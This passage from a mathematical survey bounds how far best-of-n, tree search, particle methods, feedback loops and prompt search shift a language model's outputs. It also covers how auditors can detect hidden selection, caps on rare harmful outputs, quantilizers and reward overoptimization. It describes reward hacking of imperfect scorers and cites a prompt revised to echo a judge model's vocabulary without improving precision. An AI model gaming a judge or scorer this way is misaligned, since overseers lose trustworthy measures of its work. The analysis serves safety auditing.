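A search can also delete steps it has written. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) proposes a random walk that either adds a step or deletes the latest one. When such a search draws new steps from the base model, each attempt after a deletion is another branch, so bounding the search requires either a cap on attempts or the count based on total draws.

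They show why small errors in a step-by-step scorer matter. In one example, the base model writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and the aim is to sample texts without c. If the scorer overrates partial texts ending in a by 10% but is otherwise correct, a sampler that uses it at every step writes a with probability 0.524 instead of 0.5. Over 1,000 steps, the KL divergence from the intended distribution is only 1.13 nats, but a text of all a's is e^46.5 times as likely as intended. Their walk can correct such errors because a later score may lead it to undo an earlier choice.

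### Particle methods

*Sequential Monte Carlo* extends N partial outputs, called particles, in parallel. After each step it weights every particle based on its score, then draws N particles from this set with replacement, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Particles with high weights may be drawn several times, and those with low weights may be dropped. The model then extends each copy separately.

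In the worst case, one particle takes all N places, so the branching number is N at every step and the density ratio can reach N^T. With 32 particles and ten steps, the max-divergence bound is 34.7 nats, ten times the bound for best-of-32. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) notes that later steps extend copies of the highly weighted particles, so the sample has little variety.

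We can improve on the worst case when the weights are not too unequal. Suppose that at each step the largest weight is at most e^R times the smallest. The probability of drawing any one particle is then at most 1/(1 + (N−1)e^(−R)), so its expected number of copies is at most

$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\,e^{-R}}$$

This is the density-ratio bound for soft best-of-n, applied at every step, including the final choice of one particle by weight. The product of the per-step factors bounds the expected number of times a given text survives, and hence its density ratio. For N = 32 and R = 1 the factor is 2.58 per step, which gives 9.5 nats over ten steps, compared with 34.7 in the worst case. With equal weights the factor is 1, because copying particles at random does not favour any text. If the scorer gives some particles a weight of zero, the worst-case bound applies again.

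Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, bound a different distance, the one between the output of sequential Monte Carlo and its target, which is the base distribution reweighted by the reward. If the target never makes a step more than C times as likely as the base does, and the scorer predicts rewards perfectly, their bound on the total variation distance is

$$\sqrt{\frac{T^2\,C}{N}}$$

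For ten steps and C = 2, getting within 0.1 of the target takes 20,000 particles. The structural bound for that many particles is 99 nats, but the target is at most 10·log 2, or 6.9 nats, from the base. The structural bound grows with every added particle, while the output settles near its target. However, using the 6.9-nat figure requires knowing C, which depends on the model and the reward.

Golowich and colleagues compared 32 particles with best-of-32 on the Math500 benchmark, running each method 100 times per problem, and the particle method was more accurate on most problems. Using as many particles as draws roughly equalises how much text the model writes, but not how far each method can move the model's outputs. Golowich and colleagues also propose a variant that draws continuations at every step until it has accepted N of them. In this variant, rejected continuations also count as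 branches.

### When the tree bound is loose

The bound adds the same amount for every choice, even when the candidates are usually identical. Suppose the base model gives one continuation of a block probability 0.99 and another 0.01. If the rare one scores higher, choosing the best of three candidates produces a KL divergence of 0.013 nats for this block, while the formula gives a bound of 0.432. The max-divergence bound is still nearly exact, because the rare continuation becomes 2.97 times as likely and the bound allows a factor of 3.

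The bound is looser for short blocks, since many single tokens are almost certain given the preceding text. For a 240-token reply with 16 candidates per block, Theorem B.1 gives a bound of 27.5 nats with 16-token blocks and 440 nats with single-token blocks. If every token in the reply has probability 0.8, no selection rule can raise the reply's log probability by more than 53.6 nats, because its probability would then be 1. The KL divergence never exceeds the average of −log π(y) over returned texts, so a developer with access to log probabilities can use that average as a second ceiling.

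The bound is also loose when later scores only repeat an earlier one. Suppose a scorer checks whether a reply opens with a refusal. Once the first block determines this, all continuations get the same score, so a system that breaks ties at random samples the rest of the text from the base distribution. With three candidates for each of ten blocks, the true KL divergence is at most 0.43 nats, a tenth of the bound.

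Different chains of reasoning can also lead to the same answer. A search can make one particular chain thousands of times as likely, but if 30% of the base model's chains already end in the answer 42, the probability of that answer can rise by a factor of at most about 3.3. By the data processing inequality, the bound for full texts also holds for the final answers, but it can be far higher than necessary.

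### Measuring the divergence of a search

Published measurements of how far tree search moves a language model are hard to find, even in work from 2025 and 2026. Son and colleagues report bounds for their blockwise methods, and they give sampled estimates only for trained models. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) states its guarantee in terms of the number of model queries and a coverage constant, and does not give a divergence from the base model. Golowich and colleagues measure error relative to the target.

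If log probabilities are available, one can estimate the KL divergence from the base model for blockwise best-of-n with a fixed score. The estimator d_n(ε) from Beirami and colleagues is applied to each kept block, with ε as the block's probability given the text before it, and the results are added up. By the chain rule, the average of this sum over many returned texts is an upper bound on the divergence for the whole procedure. When n = 16, a block with probability 0.5 contributes 0.69 nats, compared with 1.84 from the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. The proof requires a fixed ranking of the candidates for each block, so it covers the baseline in which Son and colleagues weight both objectives equally, but not RMOD, whose weights change with the candidates.

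## Procedures that break the assumptions

Every bound so far assumes that each candidate comes from the stated base distribution, that the count includes every draw the procedure could have returned, and that the user receives the chosen draw unaltered. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) uses a procedure that meets all three assumptions. A frozen model answers a prompt N times, independently and at one fixed temperature. A selection rule then groups the answers by meaning and returns a representative of the largest group. The best-of-n formula therefore covers this rule, with the model at that temperature as the base distribution.

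Editing the selected answer breaks the last condition. If a system picks the best of ten answers and appends a fixed warning, the result may be text the model almost never writes, so its density ratio to the base model can be very large. The limit of log 10 still holds if the output is compared with the base model's answers with the same warning appended, because both then get the same edit. This comparison doesn't help when an editor reads all ten candidates and writes a new answer from them. The editor could combine ten harmless fragments into instructions that the model would never give in one reply.

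### Removing duplicates

The section on counting draws described a system that redraws repeats until it has two *distinct* candidates. With base probabilities of 0.98 for output a and 0.01 each for b and c, output b is a candidate about half the time. A scorer that ranks b highest therefore makes it 50.01 times as likely, although two candidates seem to allow a factor of only 2.

The bound holds again if we count the discarded draws. The system makes 50.02 draws on average, and by Goc and Flamich's theorem the density ratio cannot exceed 50.02.

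If a system draws 100 answers, removes the duplicates and chooses among the rest, every bound for n = 100 still applies because the system is selecting from 100 draws. The bounds can fail if the system draws replacements for the duplicates and n includes only the answers it keeps.

Sometimes there are no discarded draws to count. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019) point out in *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* that rejecting duplicates is a way to sample without replacement, but takes many draws when a sentence has only a few valid translations. Their algorithm, Stochastic Beam Search, produces the same distribution of distinct texts in a single pass by adding random noise to the log probabilities and keeping the k highest totals. A log of this search contains two candidates and no discarded draws, but b is still a candidate half the time.

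Because the candidates have the same distribution as under rejection, we can use the number of draws that rejection *would* have needed. Let m_{j−1} be the total base probability of the first j − 1 distinct outputs. The next draw is new with probability 1 − m_{j−1}, so the mean number of draws is

$$\mathbb{E}[T]=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{1-m_{j-1}}\right]$$

The algorithm already computes the probability of every text it keeps, so its operator can evaluate this sum for each run and average over runs. For long, varied texts, the sum is only slightly above *k*. In the example, it is 51 whenever *a* comes first.

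Kool and colleagues also note that an output's chance of being in the sample is not proportional to its base probability. With k = 3, all three outputs are always candidates, so a scorer can return b every time, a ratio of 100. The formula gives a mean of 150 draws, so the bound is somewhat loose here.

Other methods choose a set of candidates for its variety. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) picks such a set from a pool of N draws and bounds the KL divergence between the intended distribution over sets and the one its sampler produces. That bound depends on each text's probability of being in the set. Computing these probabilities would require a sum over all possible strings, so the paper evaluates the bound on a small stand-in built from strings the model had produced. Bounding the KL divergence from the base model doesn't require these probabilities. The system's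 final output is always one of the pool's draws, so with 100 independent draws the output distribution's KL divergence from the base is at most 3.615 nats.

### Candidates from different distributions

Suppose candidate i comes from its own distribution πᵢ. The counting argument then gives

$$\rho(A)\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i(A)\;=\;n\,\bar\pi(A)$$

where π̄ is the equal mixture of the n distributions. The limit of log n survives, but it now measures the distance from the mixture.

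*Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (2025) generates candidates by altering the input in several ways and decoding each version greedily, always taking the most likely next token. The paper argues that a model's confidence is a better guide to quality among these candidates than among samples drawn at a higher temperature. With eight random alterations, the chosen answer has a max-divergence of at most log 8 from the greedy answer to a randomly altered input, but it may be very far from an ordinary sample for the original input. A greedy text of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.8, is 44.6 nats away, as in the beam search example.

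### Feedback

Letting the generator see earlier attempts has a larger effect. Suppose a puzzle's answer is a six-digit code, which the model guesses at random with probability 10⁻⁶ of being right. After the first attempt, a grader replies with the correct code, and the model copies it half the time. The second draw is then right with probability 0.5, so the density ratio is 500,000 after two draws.

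Feedback can change outputs even when it contains no information about quality. In *Ladders in Chaos*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had language models translate English text into six languages. In one condition, the model produced up to 30 independent translations. In the other, the model saw its earlier translations and received the same request each time, "Please translate again for a better version." For Qwen3-32B, the average score on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, rose from 81.33 in the first round to 82.11 in the second without any selection.

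Independent and sequential attempts differ most under greedy decoding. Independent attempts are then identical, so best-of-n changes nothing, but Wu and colleagues found that sequential attempts still vary enough for selection to help. A single greedy attempt always gives the same translation, so a procedure that ever returns a different one has an infinite density ratio relative to that base.

We can still bound the shift if we measure it from a different reference distribution. In the experiments, the metric that picked the final translation never influenced how later translations were generated. The mixture bound therefore applies, and the best of 30 rounds has a max-divergence of at most log 30, or 3.40 nats, from the translation in a randomly chosen round. The best-of-n formula would give 2.43 nats, but it applies only to the independent translations.

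### The K-message bound

When scores or comments do flow back, the bound depends on how much they can convey. Suppose the generator receives one of K possible messages after each attempt, for r messages in all, and the system returns the last attempt. We can fix the generator's random choices in advance. Each sequence of messages then leads to one definite final output, so there are at most K^r candidates, and the real output is one of them. Applying the mixture bound to these candidates gives

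$$\rho(A)\;\le\;K^{r}\,\sigma(A)$$

where σ is the distribution of the final output when every message is chosen uniformly at random. Each message adds at most log K to the max-divergence, however cleverly the grader chooses it. If the system may return any of the r + 1 attempts, there is a further factor of r + 1, and the reference is a random attempt from the process with random messages.

In the code example, K is a million. If the grader replied with a random code, the model would be right with probability 10⁻⁶, so the true factor of 500,000 is half the bound. A model that always copied the code would reach the bound.

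Several rounds of short messages can achieve nearly as much. A model that repeatedly halves the range, and is told "higher" or "lower" after each wrong guess, finds any six-digit code within 20 guesses. Nineteen such replies can raise the chance of reaching a given code by a factor of at most 2¹⁹, or 524,288, compared with random replies. A code that the model would reach only on its twentieth guess meets this limit exactly, because random replies lead to it once in 2¹⁹ attempts.

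*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves the same inequality for an analyst who chooses each test after seeing earlier results from the same dataset, and so may fit chance patterns in it. If each of K possible messages would, on its own, lead to a misleading result with probability at most β, then a message that depends on the data does so with probability at most K·β. The paper also shows that these factors multiply over rounds. Its version compares the real process with the worst fixed message, while the one above compares it with the average over random messages.

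The table shows how quickly the limit grows over ten messages.

| Message after each attempt | K | Limit after ten messages (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Always "try again" | 1 | 0 |
| Pass or fail | 2 | 6.9 |
| Score from 1 to 10 | 10 | 23.0 |
| 100 tokens of free text, vocabulary of 100,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰ | 11,513 |

The last row is useless, because 11,513 nats is far more than even the greedy text's 44.6. The reference is useless too, because random sequences of tokens are gibberish, and a model's responses to them don't matter here.

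A more sensible reference uses comments drawn from a language model that has not seen the attempts. A comment with probability w under that model then adds at most log(1/w) instead of log K. For a 100-token comment in which each token has probability 0.3, this is 120 nats, which is still far too much.

The zero in the first row means only that a constant message adds nothing relative to the process that contains it. That process can itself differ from a single attempt, as the translation experiment shows.

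### Searching over prompts

A developer who revises a prompt until the score stops rising is also sending the generator a message in the form of the prompt. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares training, selection and prompt revision as ways of optimising a system against an imperfect scorer. Limiting prompt length makes the number of possible prompts finite, but Wahi observes that this alone gives no useful bound on KL divergence.

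The K-message bound shows that such a limit is weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 there are 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens, so choosing one can add 230 nats, and the reference is again a random string. The prompt's length gives no bound on the KL divergence relative to the original prompt. Suppose a model replies with only the word "yes" once in a million answers, and the instruction "Answer every question with the word yes" raises this to 99%. Those seven words produce a KL divergence of at least 13.6 nats.

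Counting edits has the same weakness. Wahi notes that one edit can replace a large block of text, and that many small edits, each within the limit, can add up to a large change. A one-line instruction may also alter behaviour much more than a long addition does.

Measured behaviour can at least give a lower bound on KL divergence. In a production case that Wahi cites, a revised prompt raised the share of outputs whose stated reasons satisfied a judge model from 23.1% to 80.0%. The prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision in identifying defects was unchanged. If both figures refer to the same inputs, the data processing inequality implies that the KL divergence of the new outputs from the old is at least 0.72 nats, and it could be much higher.

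Evolutionary search feeds each selected text back to the model. Suppose a system runs ten rounds, each time drawing 20 variants of its current best text and giving the model the winner as the next starting point. Each winner is one of 20 draws given the previous winner, so this is blockwise best-of-n with whole texts as blocks. The max-divergence is at most 10·log 20, or 30.0 nats, and if the variants in each round are independent, the KL divergence is at most 20.5 nats. Log 200, or 5.3 nats, is not a valid bound even though the search produces only 200 texts, because later texts depend on earlier selections. The valid bounds are relative to ten rounds of variation without selection, and they fail if the model also sees scores or critiques, which count as further messages.

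Many systems run best-of-n on top of an optimised prompt. Wahi points out that the best-of-n formula then measures the distance from the model with the optimised prompt, and that adding KL divergences does not give the distance from the model with the original prompt.

### Selection that nobody counts

People also select outputs before and after the procedure that an auditor sees. Suppose a service returns the best of ten answers, and a user generates five replies and keeps the one she likes most. Twenty people do this, and a forum features the most striking result. If every reply starts from the same prompt and the draws are independent, the counts multiply, and the featured reply has been selected from 10 × 5 × 20 = 1,000 draws.

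| Text | Base draws behind it | Max-divergence limit (nats) | KL limit (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply from the service | 10 | 2.30 | 1.40 |
| The reply one user keeps | 10 × 5 = 50 | 3.91 | 2.93 |
| The reply the forum features | 50 × 20 = 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.91 |

An answer with base probability 10⁻⁵ can appear in at most one in 10,000 of the service's replies, but in up to 1% of featured texts. The provider's figure of 2.30 nats is correct for the replies it sends but too low for the featured text, which is what most people read. If the user types "try again" in the same conversation instead of regenerating, the first answer is part of the model's input, so the bounds for feedback apply.

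Developers who choose among runs face the same problem. If a developer runs a 100-question test eight times and publishes the best run, the whole set of 100 answers is one of eight draws, so its max-divergence is at most log 8, or 2.08 nats. Choosing the best of eight answers separately for each question raises the limit for the whole set to 100·log 8, or 208 nats. Dwork and colleagues describe the statistical version, in which researchers test many predictors on the same held-out data and report only the best. Dwork and colleagues consider this easy to correct for when the full list of predictors is known and does not depend on the data. Choosing among separately trained models is a different case, because training has no structural bound.

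### A different base

The draws may all come from one distribution that differs from the documented one. Let π be the documented base and π′ the distribution the system samples from. Max-divergences add here as they do over successive rounds of selection, so the bound relative to π is the procedure's own bound plus the max-divergence of π′ from π, which can be much the larger term. For example, sampling at temperature T replaces each next-token probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose every position in a 200-token text offers two tokens, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. At T = 0.7 these become 0.879 and 0.121. The likelier token's probability rises by a factor of 1.098, or 0.094 nats, so over 200 tokens the max-divergence from T = 1 is 18.8 nats. Best-of-10 at this temperature therefore has a max-divergence limit of 21.1 nats relative to T = 1, compared with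 2.3 nats relative to the distribution it samples from.

The results are similar for KL divergence. The change of temperature alone amounts to 4.4 nats, while best-of-10 alone can add at most 1.4. The mixed rule for successive rounds bounds the two together at 1.4 + 18.8 = 20.2 nats, and the inequality from *Shifted Composition III* gives a tighter bound of 10.4.

Temperatures above 1 make rare tokens more likely. At T = 2, a token with probability 10⁻⁶ can become about 1,000 times as likely at a single position.

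Truncation removes unlikely tokens before sampling. A common version keeps the most likely tokens that together have at least 95% of the probability, then rescales their probabilities. This is rejection sampling at every position, so each token's density ratio is at most 1/0.95, and 200 tokens add at most 10.3 nats to the max-divergence. But if the documentation describes the truncated sampler and the server uses the full distribution, the system can return texts that have probability zero under the stated base, and the max-divergence is infinite.

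A provider may also serve a compressed copy of a model, a newer version, or the same model with a hidden system prompt. If the served model's probability for any token is always at most 1.001 times the stated model's, the difference adds at most 1 nat over 1,000 tokens. Proving this limit requires access to both models' probabilities at every position that could arise. Without such a limit, a third party can rely only on a bound relative to the served model.

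### What a third party would have to check

Wahi recommends logging candidates, prompt versions, scorer versions and the origin of training data. The scorer version may explain why a text was selected, but it isn't needed to calculate the selection bounds, which hold for any scorer. That calculation requires the items below.

| To check | What a log can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Number of draws | The recorded candidates, including duplicates and failures | Draws that the system never recorded |
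| Prompt for each draw | Whether earlier attempts or comments entered the prompt | Text that another part of the system added later |
| Sampler | The recorded model, temperature and truncation | Whether the server used those settings |
| Randomness | The recorded random seeds | Whether the operator tried other seeds first |
| Returned text | Whether it matches a candidate exactly | Later edits, or a user's choice among several replies |

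Comparing the n recorded prompts is a simple check that detects most feedback from earlier draws to later ones. If all n are identical, no draw depended on an earlier one through its prompt.

Selection of the random seed is easier to overlook. A *seed* is the number from which a program generates its random choices. An operator could try 1,000 seeds in private, find one that gives the desired text, and then run the official system once with that seed. The log would show one draw and a complete record of the settings, but the true count is 1,000. Reusing a seed within a batch makes the candidates copies of one another. This is less serious, because the limit of log n still holds as long as the seed itself was random. The smaller best-of-n formula and the bound by mean number of draws both require more than a random seed.

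Statistical tests help only with large deviations. An auditor can compare logged candidates with fresh samples from the stated model. But if tampering has raised an output's probability from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, there is about a 90% chance that a log of 1,000 draws won't contain that output.

A stronger check is possible if the software reproduces the same text from the same seed. The provider first commits to a model, a sampler and the exact prompt, and the auditor then supplies n random seeds. The returned text must match the output from one of those seeds, so private draws no longer matter. The auditor can confirm the match by rerunning a random sample of requests. This doesn't require seeing the scorer, but the auditor needs access to the model or someone to run it for them.

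## What a bound guarantees about harm and reward

Suppose a system returns one of 100 independent draws, and the base model gives a dangerous answer, such as working instructions for a weapon, once in a million draws. By the counting argument, selection can raise the probability of that answer to at most 100 × 10⁻⁶, or one in 10,000. Papers usually convert the 100 draws into a KL divergence of at most 3.615 nats. That KL bound alone is consistent with a dangerous answer in nearly a third of replies.

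### What a KL bound says about a rare event

Let A be an event with base probability ε and probability P after selection. By the data processing inequality, recording only whether an output falls in A cannot increase the KL divergence, so

$$D_{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)\;\ge\;P\log\frac{P}{\varepsilon}+(1-P)\log\frac{1-P}{1-\varepsilon}\;\ge\;P\log\frac1\varepsilon-h(P)$$

where h(P) = −P log P − (1−P) log(1−P), which never exceeds log 2. Rearranging gives

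$$P\;\le\;\frac{D_{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\log 2}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$$

For 3.615 nats and ε = 10⁻⁶, this is 4.308/13.816, or 0.31. A tighter derivation would hardly lower it, because raising the event's probability to 0.306 and scaling everything else down evenly gives a KL divergence of 3.615 nats, which the KL bound permits.

| Base probability | Cap from 100 draws | Cap from 3.615 nats |
|---|---|---|
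| 10⁻³ | 0.1 | 0.62 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 0.31 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.21 |
| 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.16 |

When the event's probability drops from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², the first cap falls by a factor of a million, but the KL cap only halves. An auditor who knows the number of draws should therefore use that number directly.

Rényi divergences of higher order lose less. Hölder's inequality gives

$$\rho(A)\;\le\;\big(e^{D_\alpha}\,\pi(A)\big)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$$

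With the best-of-100 bounds and ε = 10⁻⁶, the cap is 0.0071 at order 2 and 0.0002 at order 10. It approaches 0.0001 as the order grows.

The difference matters most for step-by-step selection. The tree with ten blocks and three candidates per block has a largest density ratio of 3¹⁰, so it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to as much as 0.059. Its KL bound is 4.32 nats, not much above the 3.62 of best-of-100, but its cap on the rare event's probability is 590 times as high. If that event is a dangerous answer and a service answers a million requests a day, the base model would give an average of one dangerous answer a day, best-of-100 up to 100, and the tree up to 59,000.

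These caps also hold for averages over prompts. The factor n is the same for every prompt, so the overall rate of dangerous answers rises by at most a factor of n, even if a few prompts account for nearly all of them. If 3 million unselected outputs from typical traffic contain no dangerous answer, then with 95% confidence the base rate is below 10⁻⁶ and the best-of-100 rate is below 10⁻⁴ for any scorer. A developer could instead test 30,000 selected answers, which takes the same 3 million draws but leaves far fewer answers to read. If none are dangerous, the test supports the same 10⁻⁴ ceiling, but only for the scorer it used.

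The caps are calculated for the worst possible scorer. A scorer that ranks dangerous answers last makes them rarer than under the base model, but we can't tell from the number of draws whether a given scorer ranks them that way.

### Average harm and quantilizers

Harms differ in severity, and the density ratio covers this too. Let c(y) be the harm done by output y, measured on any scale that starts at zero. If no density ratio r(y) exceeds n, then

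$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[c]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r\,c]\;\le\;n\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c]$$

This inequality is the basis of quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces them as an alternative to agents that maximise expected utility. Such agents can go wrong when the utility function leaves out something the operators care about. The paper's example is an agent that must make money on the stock market and disregards whether it causes a crash.

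A quantilizer with fraction q ranks the possible actions by utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times as large. This holds for every non-negative harm function, including ones nobody specified. Any design with the same guarantee must also keep every action at most 1/q times as likely, because all the harm could come from a single action. Among such designs, the quantilizer has the highest expected utility, because it puts as much probability as the limit allows on the best actions. Rejection sampling that accepts only the top-scoring fraction q is a quantilizer, and best-of-n has the same harm limit when n = 1/q.

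The guarantee assumes that the base distribution is safe on average. Suppose the base causes a million dollars of damage with probability 10⁻⁶, an average of one dollar per action. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 then causes at most 100 dollars of damage per action on average. If the damage is 10 billion dollars instead, the limit on the average rises to a million dollars per action, which offers little reassurance.

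The guarantee also requires that an action's harm not depend on how often the system takes it. One trader's order to sell a stock is harmless, but thousands of copies of an agent placing the same order at once might cause the crash in MIRI's example. The average harm of single orders would not include the harm from that crash.

### A ceiling on the score

A limit on movement also limits how far the average score can rise. Mroueh proves this for scores that are *sub-Gaussian* under the base, which means roughly that extreme scores are no more common than under a normal distribution. Formally, with μ for the mean score, every real λ must satisfy

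$$\log\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[e^{\lambda(s-\mu)}\big]\;\le\;\frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

For a normal score, σ is the standard deviation. To derive the ceiling, compare ρ with the base tilted by exp(λs). The KL divergence between them cannot be negative, and writing it out gives

$$\lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\rho[s]-\mu\big)\;\le\;D_{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\log\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[e^{\lambda(s-\mu)}\big]\;\le\;D_{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

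Dividing by λ and choosing the λ that makes the right-hand side smallest gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\rho[s]-\mu\;\le\;\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,D_{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)}$$

For best-of-n, one substitutes the best-of-n formula. With σ = 1, the results are close to the true gain for a normal score.

| n | Ceiling on the gain | True gain, normal score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.68 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.69 | 2.51 |
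| 1000 | 3.44 | 3.24 |

Mroueh stresses that a better algorithm cannot exceed this ceiling at a given KL divergence. The gain can exceed it only if the score takes extreme values more often than a sub-Gaussian score does. An exponentially distributed score with standard deviation 1 is not sub-Gaussian, and best-of-100 raises its mean by 4.19. For such scores, Mroueh adds a term proportional to the KL divergence. At n = 100 this term is 3.62, which raises the ceiling from 2.69 to 6.30.

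If scores lie in an interval of width 1, the total variation bound is more useful. At n = 100 it limits the gain to 0.945, while the corresponding square-root bound, √(KL/2), gives 1.34, which is uninformative because the gain cannot exceed 1.

### From score to true reward

The score is only a proxy for the true reward, which is what the developer wants. The error is the score minus the true reward, so the gain in average true reward is the gain in average score minus the increase in average error.

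If the error always lies within an interval of width M, its average can grow by at most M times the total variation distance. Wahi gives the looser bound M√(KL/2). Mroueh assumes that the score is never off by more than δ, so M = 2δ. The average error can then grow by at most 1.89δ at n = 100. But verifying that assumption would require checking every possible output.

It is easier to measure the average error on a sample from the base model. Let ε₂ be the root-mean-square error there. The growth in the average error is the base average of (r − 1)·e, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

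$$\mathbb{E}_\rho[e]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]\;\le\;\sqrt{\chi^2}\;\varepsilon_2\;\le\;\frac{n-1}{\sqrt{2n-1}}\;\varepsilon_2$$

where the last step uses the chi-squared bound for best-of-n. A similar product of distortion and root-mean-square error appears in the analysis by Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*.

Take a normal score with standard deviation 1 and a root-mean-square error of 0.1.

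| n | Gain in score | Largest growth in error | Guaranteed gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.21 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.70 | 1.81 |
| 1000 | 3.24 | 2.23 | 1.01 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 7.07 | −3.22 |

The gain in score grows like the square root of log n, while the possible error grows like the square root of n. Even with an accurate scorer, the guarantee is therefore strongest at some n, here about 100, and eventually becomes worthless as n increases. Real errors are usually less damaging than this worst case, in which the error is concentrated on the outputs that selection favors most.

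### Heavy-tailed errors

A bound on the KL divergence alone can fail to limit the average score when scoring errors are heavy-tailed, which means that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the average score can then rise by any amount at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average stays near the base model's even as the score rises.

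Their construction raises the total probability of all errors above a threshold t to c/t, for a fixed c, and scales down the probabilities of all other errors. Suppose errors exceed t with probability t⁻³, for t of at least 1, so that the average error is 1.5. With t = 10,000 and c = 10, errors above t have base probability 10⁻¹² and average 15,000. Raising their probability to 0.001 lifts the overall average from 1.5 to 16.5, at a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. With t = 1,000,000 and the same c, the average rises by the same amount at a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. The same construction works if the heavy-tailed quantity is harm instead of scoring error, so a small KL divergence doesn't prevent a large increase in average harm.

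A limit on the density ratio does prevent it. In the example, the ratio is a billion at the first threshold and ten trillion at the second, so a rule that returns one of its draws would need at least a billion draws to produce the first distribution and at least ten trillion to produce the second. With 100 draws, the worst distribution that the ratio limit allows is the base restricted to the 1% of outputs with the largest errors, where the average error is 6.96. Best-of-100 with a scorer that ranks by error alone reaches an average error of 6.29.

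But a bounded ratio doesn't guarantee any improvement. Kwa and colleagues also study rejection sampling that accepts only outputs whose score exceeds a threshold. If the errors in the score are independent of the true reward and have much heavier tails, the average true reward of accepted outputs returns to the base average as the threshold rises, because nearly every accepted output passes due to a large error. If the errors are independent but have light enough tails, and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward instead grows without limit.

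To test whether real scorers have heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and, with Starling, 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. Most of the results looked light-tailed, though Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling rated as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that returning it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by about 0.02. These tests measured total scores, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them. The search also covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

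Light tails are not enough if errors depend on the true reward. In one of their examples, the true reward is a standard normal variable, and the scorer adds noise with standard deviation 2 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1 but is otherwise exact. The noise averages zero at every level of true reward. As the threshold rises, however, nearly all accepted outputs come from the noisy range, and their average true reward levels off instead of growing. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. A direct calculation gives 1, because noise most easily lifts an output over the threshold when its true reward is already near 1.)

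### The overoptimization curves

Kwa and colleagues suggest that this dependence also explains overoptimization, the pattern in which true reward rose and then fell in Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments. Those experiments used small reward models as scorers and a larger one as the true reward.

The sub-Gaussian upper bound is a straight line when plotted against their horizontal axis, the square root of the best-of-n formula. Mroueh therefore attributes the observed rise of scores in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence to how base scores are distributed, not to a special property of language models or of the training method.

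The axis compresses large n. Between n = 1000 and n = 60,000, its value rises by 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16, while the cap on a rare event's probability rises by a factor of 60. The curves show average reward, so a harm too rare to affect the average could become much more frequent between those two points without the curves showing it.

Distance along the axis also doesn't determine where the true reward peaks. Wahi illustrates this with five possible outputs and two faulty scorers. One scorer gives its top rating to an output with base probability 0.005 and true reward 0.1, and the other to an output with base probability 0.5 and true reward 0. The values in the table follow from the probabilities and rewards Wahi specifies.

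| n | Best-of-n formula (nats) | True reward, rare output overrated | True reward, common output overrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.477 | 0.179 |
| 8 | 1.204 | 0.680 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 3.615 | 0.290 | 0.000 |

With the first scorer, eight draws more than double the true reward, but 100 draws leave it slightly below where it started. With the second, even one extra draw lowers the true reward, so no single limit on n or on KL divergence would be right for both scorers.

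### Finding the peak

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues try to find the n at which true reward peaks for a given scorer in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). Increasing n shifts probability from outputs whose score quantile is below e^(−1/n) to outputs above it. At n = 100 this boundary is about 0.99, so further draws help only if the top 1% of outputs by score are truly better than the ones they displace.

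Their Theorem 1 states that, for any bounded and non-negative true reward, the average true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once. It could rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. As stated, the theorem is too strong. Suppose an answer is good if its score quantile is between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.999, and bad otherwise. Best-of-n then returns a good answer with probability

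$$0.9^n-0.5^n+1-0.999^n$$

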